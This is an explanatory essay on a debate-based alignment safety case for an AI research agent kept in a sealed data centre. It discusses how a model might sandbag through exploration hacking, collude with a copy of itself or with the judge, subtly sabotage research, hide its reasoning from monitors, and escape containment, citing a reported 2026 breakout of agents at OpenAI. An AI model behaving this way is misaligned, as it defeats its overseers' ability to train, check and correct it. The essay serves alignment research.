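A benefits office that delegates decisions to AI can check a sample against the applicants' files, but an AI company whose models do research that its staff can't fully check needs some other reason to trust the results. One option is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, four AISI researchers (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) work out what such an argument would need if it relied on debate. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they don't think anyone could make a strong case from it today.

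The example is an agent that does AI research inside the company that built it and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. Developers send a question to a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works there for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. A second copy of the model, which can't run code, advises the researchers directly. Trusting this copy would require a separate argument, because it could try to manipulate them.

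The case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When both debaters play that well, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the system is in use, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with error rate ε can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

### What the game has to reward

Developers can't show that good debating leads to true answers by grading the answers, because the system is meant for questions they can't grade. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with M, a hypothetical procedure in which human judges assess every branch of a tree containing every possible argument and counterargument. M is far too large to run. A debate follows only one branch, but if both debaters can foresee how the other branches would go, it should reach the same verdict as M.

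Whether debate matches M depends on how well it handles obfuscated arguments. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate for this, and Buhl and colleagues were optimistic that it would work. A proof for prover-estimator debate has since appeared, with the limits described earlier. In a forum comment, Irving argues that later experiments on scalable oversight were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said, "We don't have a good solution to this problem."

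It is an assumption that M itself would reach the truth. M can use only what somebody can put into an argument, which leaves out much of what experts know from experience. If each judge sees only one branch, M could also accept the kind of ambiguous argument that cross-examination guards against but prover-estimator debate doesn't. Real debaters only approximate M, so M's arguments also have to be stable, and the sketch has only a placeholder for evidence that they are.

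### What training has to achieve

Developers can see when training has stopped improving the debaters, but it is much harder to show that the debaters have reached their best possible play. Buhl and colleagues point out that computers can quickly solve games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is not such a game, and they call this evidence weak. Training experiments since then have had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues' solver improved, but their critic learned to dispute correct solutions. The safety case needs both debaters to be honest when they play their best.

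Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. Suppose Bob wins 60% of his debates and knows an objection that would raise this to 90%, but would also reveal something he wants to hide. If he uses it once in a thousand debates, it will come up about ten times in 10,000 debates, and training will make it more common. If he uses it once in a billion, it will almost certainly never come up, and his win rate will level off at 60%, as if he had nothing left to learn.

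The case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up much reward. Nobody knows how to get one. One idea is to have a model the developers trust make many attempts at each debate and keep the best, which sets a minimum standard for the trained model. Another is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If he can't reduce her reward much, she was probably playing close to her best. But Bob is the same model, so he may be holding back too. Buhl and colleagues expect developers will need new methods for examining the model's internals.

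They do see an advantage in this framing. Developers would only have to show that no strategy with a much higher reward remained untried, rather than define scheming or detect it directly. That is a clearer question, provided the reward itself is right.

### Why training never stops, and why the stakes must be low

A model could play well throughout training and then change once it is in use, either because the questions are different or because its good play was deceptive. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training it during use. Debates assess every answer and action, and developers update the model after every k answers or actions. The finished paper gets a stricter check, in which several debates must all find it sound, but this also rejects more sound papers. If each debate independently rejects 5% of sound papers, requiring five approvals rejects about 23% of them.

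Continued training corrects a mistake only after the model has made it, so the argument works only where no single mistake is disastrous. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost and T the number of decisions. Compared with a fully aligned system, the total loss is at most of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The first term is the cost of correcting errors late, and the second is the cost of errors that debate never catches. Suppose a decision can cost at most £100, k is 100 and ε′ is 0.1%. Ignoring constants, the average loss per decision is about £10 over a million decisions and 20p over ten billion, and it never falls below 10p. If one decision could cost £10 billion, that minimum would be £10 million per decision, which is too high for the bound to be reassuring.

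For the research agent, Buhl and colleagues argue that sabotage would require several bad actions, more than the agent could take in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 0.1% and sabotage requires ten bad actions. The average run would then contain one bad action. If bad actions occurred at random, only about one run in nine million would contain ten or more.

But ε limits only the average error rate. A model that behaved perfectly in nine runs and took ten bad actions in the tenth would have the same average as one that took one bad action in every run. Resetting the data centre wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because copies could all follow the same rule without communicating, such as a rule to sabotage only research on detecting deception. Buhl and colleagues mention this possibility. A convincing case would need a limit on how far errors can cluster, which is harder to establish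 than a limit on the average.

The setting also has to be as secure as the sketch assumes. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* how AI agents broke loose within OpenAI in May 2026 and soon reached the internet. A data centre with no outside connection should be harder to leave, but a developer could no longer simply assert that its containment works.

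### Two copies of one model

Debate relies on Bob to expose Alice's false claims, though both may be copies of one model. If that model is disposed to convince people of a particular falsehood, each copy can infer that the other probably is too. Alice states the falsehood, Bob raises a weak objection, and the judge sees what looks like an ordinary debate.

The reply is that Bob loses reward by going easy on Alice. Training reinforces winning behavior, so it should produce a Bob who attacks her properly, even if he would have preferred not to. This reply holds as long as Bob sometimes tries a proper attack. If neither copy ever does, training has nothing to reinforce, and the debaters are exploration hacking together. An exploration guarantee would rule this out, but without one the objection stands.

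It is hard to say how likely current models are to do this. An AISI report from December 2025, summarised in CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), found that models could sometimes underperform deliberately when told to, with no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. That finding is a year old, and a model good at holding back would leave little evidence. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the agents of summer 2026 as coordinating to cheat on tasks and even sacrificing themselves. Those agents weren't competing for reward as debaters do, so the comparison is loose, but cooperation between copies is no longer far-fetched.

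Collusion with the judge would be worse. In the sketch, the judge is a model that imitates people's verdicts. If it favours Alice's falsehood, Bob gets no reward for even his best objection, and more exploration won't help. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge model is capable of such scheming. They admit that a judge good enough for the job might be capable of it, and hope that whatever keeps the debaters honest would also work on the judge.

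### Correct answers and bad aims

A model can win debates by telling the truth and still have goals its developers would strongly oppose. The most dangerous system might answer every question correctly until it had a good opportunity to pursue such goals. Rewarding correct answers would give it no incentive to reveal them sooner.

UK AISI's forum version of the sketch distinguishes outer alignment, where the reward reflects what developers want, from inner alignment, where the model keeps pursuing it in new situations. Debate addresses outer alignment. Continued training is supposed to deal with enough of the inner alignment problem, but only when the stakes are low.

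According to the safety case, the agent couldn't do unacceptable damage even if a skilled adversary had chosen each of its remaining errors to do the most harm. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the model having good aims. This is reasonable for a research agent in a sealed data centre, but it doesn't justify trusting the same model with a power grid.

Even in the data centre, the agent could write a misleading paper that contains no false statements, for example by testing a safety method only on the kinds of model where it works. A debate about whether the paper contains untrue claims could miss this. Debating each of the agent's actions might help, but each choice could look reasonable on its own. Buhl and colleagues say that catching this kind of harm may require other methods.

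Buhl and colleagues have some ideas for higher-stakes settings, though they are "far from confident" in them. The system could propose many actions and debate them before taking any, so that training corrects it before it does harm. They also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes when judging the most serious errors. But a debater looking for the judge's blind spots would have good reason to search for serious errors that the judge would miss.

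### When people are wrong at the base

If most people share a misconception, M contains it too, and training the debaters better only makes them reach M's wrong answer more reliably. More capable AI doesn't fix this, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case.

The sketch responds partly by limiting debate to AI research questions that don't involve value judgments, where it expects less bias. It proposes testing judges on mathematics and other subjects with known answers, and perhaps letting debaters block questions that people tend to get wrong. But a judge who is reliable about mathematics may not be reliable about whether an experiment was worth running. It is also unknown how low the rate of systematic error has to be, so a developer could collect many test results and still not know whether they were good enough.

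### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving debated these issues for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of a bestselling book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone. Irving had left AISI and become chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation working on aligning superintelligence. gustaf (2026) published a written version of the debate in *Transcript*.

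Yudkowsky and Irving began by taking turns to state a belief while the other held up a hand to show how much he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Resolution might make a difference, before discussing scalable oversight in depth.

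Yudkowsky's statement is about institutions, so a better debate protocol would address only part of it. A company would also have to gather the evidence for a safety case honestly and hold back a valuable system if the case failed.

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving used the example of Robert Moses to show what an opponent can add. Moses slipped clauses that gave him power into New York state bills, and legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. A second Moses, just as skilled and opposed to the first, would have pointed them out. Developers can create such an opponent for an AI, and can intervene throughout the AI's training.

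But he doesn't claim that debate already works. He said that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified mathematical setting, that any current method of scalable oversight would hold up at superhuman ability. He also said that today's models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours. If he is right, that may partly explain why rebuttals made so little difference in several experiments, and those experiments provide little evidence about systems that could use rebuttals well.

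Resolution plans to divide its research among six areas, including scalable oversight, learning theory and the study of the personas that models pick up from human text. Irving thinks AI companies do hardly any theory, and that AI can speed it up because computers can check proofs. He hopes to show developers that one training method overcomes a known obstacle and another doesn't, so that they can try the better one at scale. He guesses that a combination of approaches will work. Although he disagrees with Yudkowsky, he thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years and that developers should already have slowed down.

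Paul Christiano, who proposed debate with Irving in 2018, is also cautious. According to the interview summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves. People would then have to decide whether to believe those systems' alignment research, which makes the sketch's modest example more important than it looks.

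### When the model doesn't show its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts about how such oversight might weaken. AISI's December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to.

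A debate judge doesn't need to see how a debater reached its answer. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' study never saw this reasoning. Dividing 9 by 3 shows that 9 isn't prime, regardless of how the debater found out. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he often guesses an answer first and produces the reasons afterwards. Those reasons can still be good, and the opponent can attack them as usual.

Losing readable private reasoning does more damage to the rest of the safety case. If a debater writes in its private reasoning that it will leave out its best objection, developers can catch it holding back. If it decides this without writing anything down, they have to rely on methods for examining the model's internals, which aren't ready. The same applies to a judge model that favours one side.

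Silent reasoning could also make the truth harder to defend, because a model that immediately recognises a flawed experiment still has to construct an argument for the judge. Buhl and colleagues warn that such an argument could require a very large tree of claims. The judge might then see a simpler defence for a false answer than for the true one. AISI's finding doesn't show that this happens, since a model that can solve a problem silently may still be able to explain the solution when asked. Researchers could test this by having models defend answers they reached with and without written reasoning, then comparing how often the judge picks the true answer.
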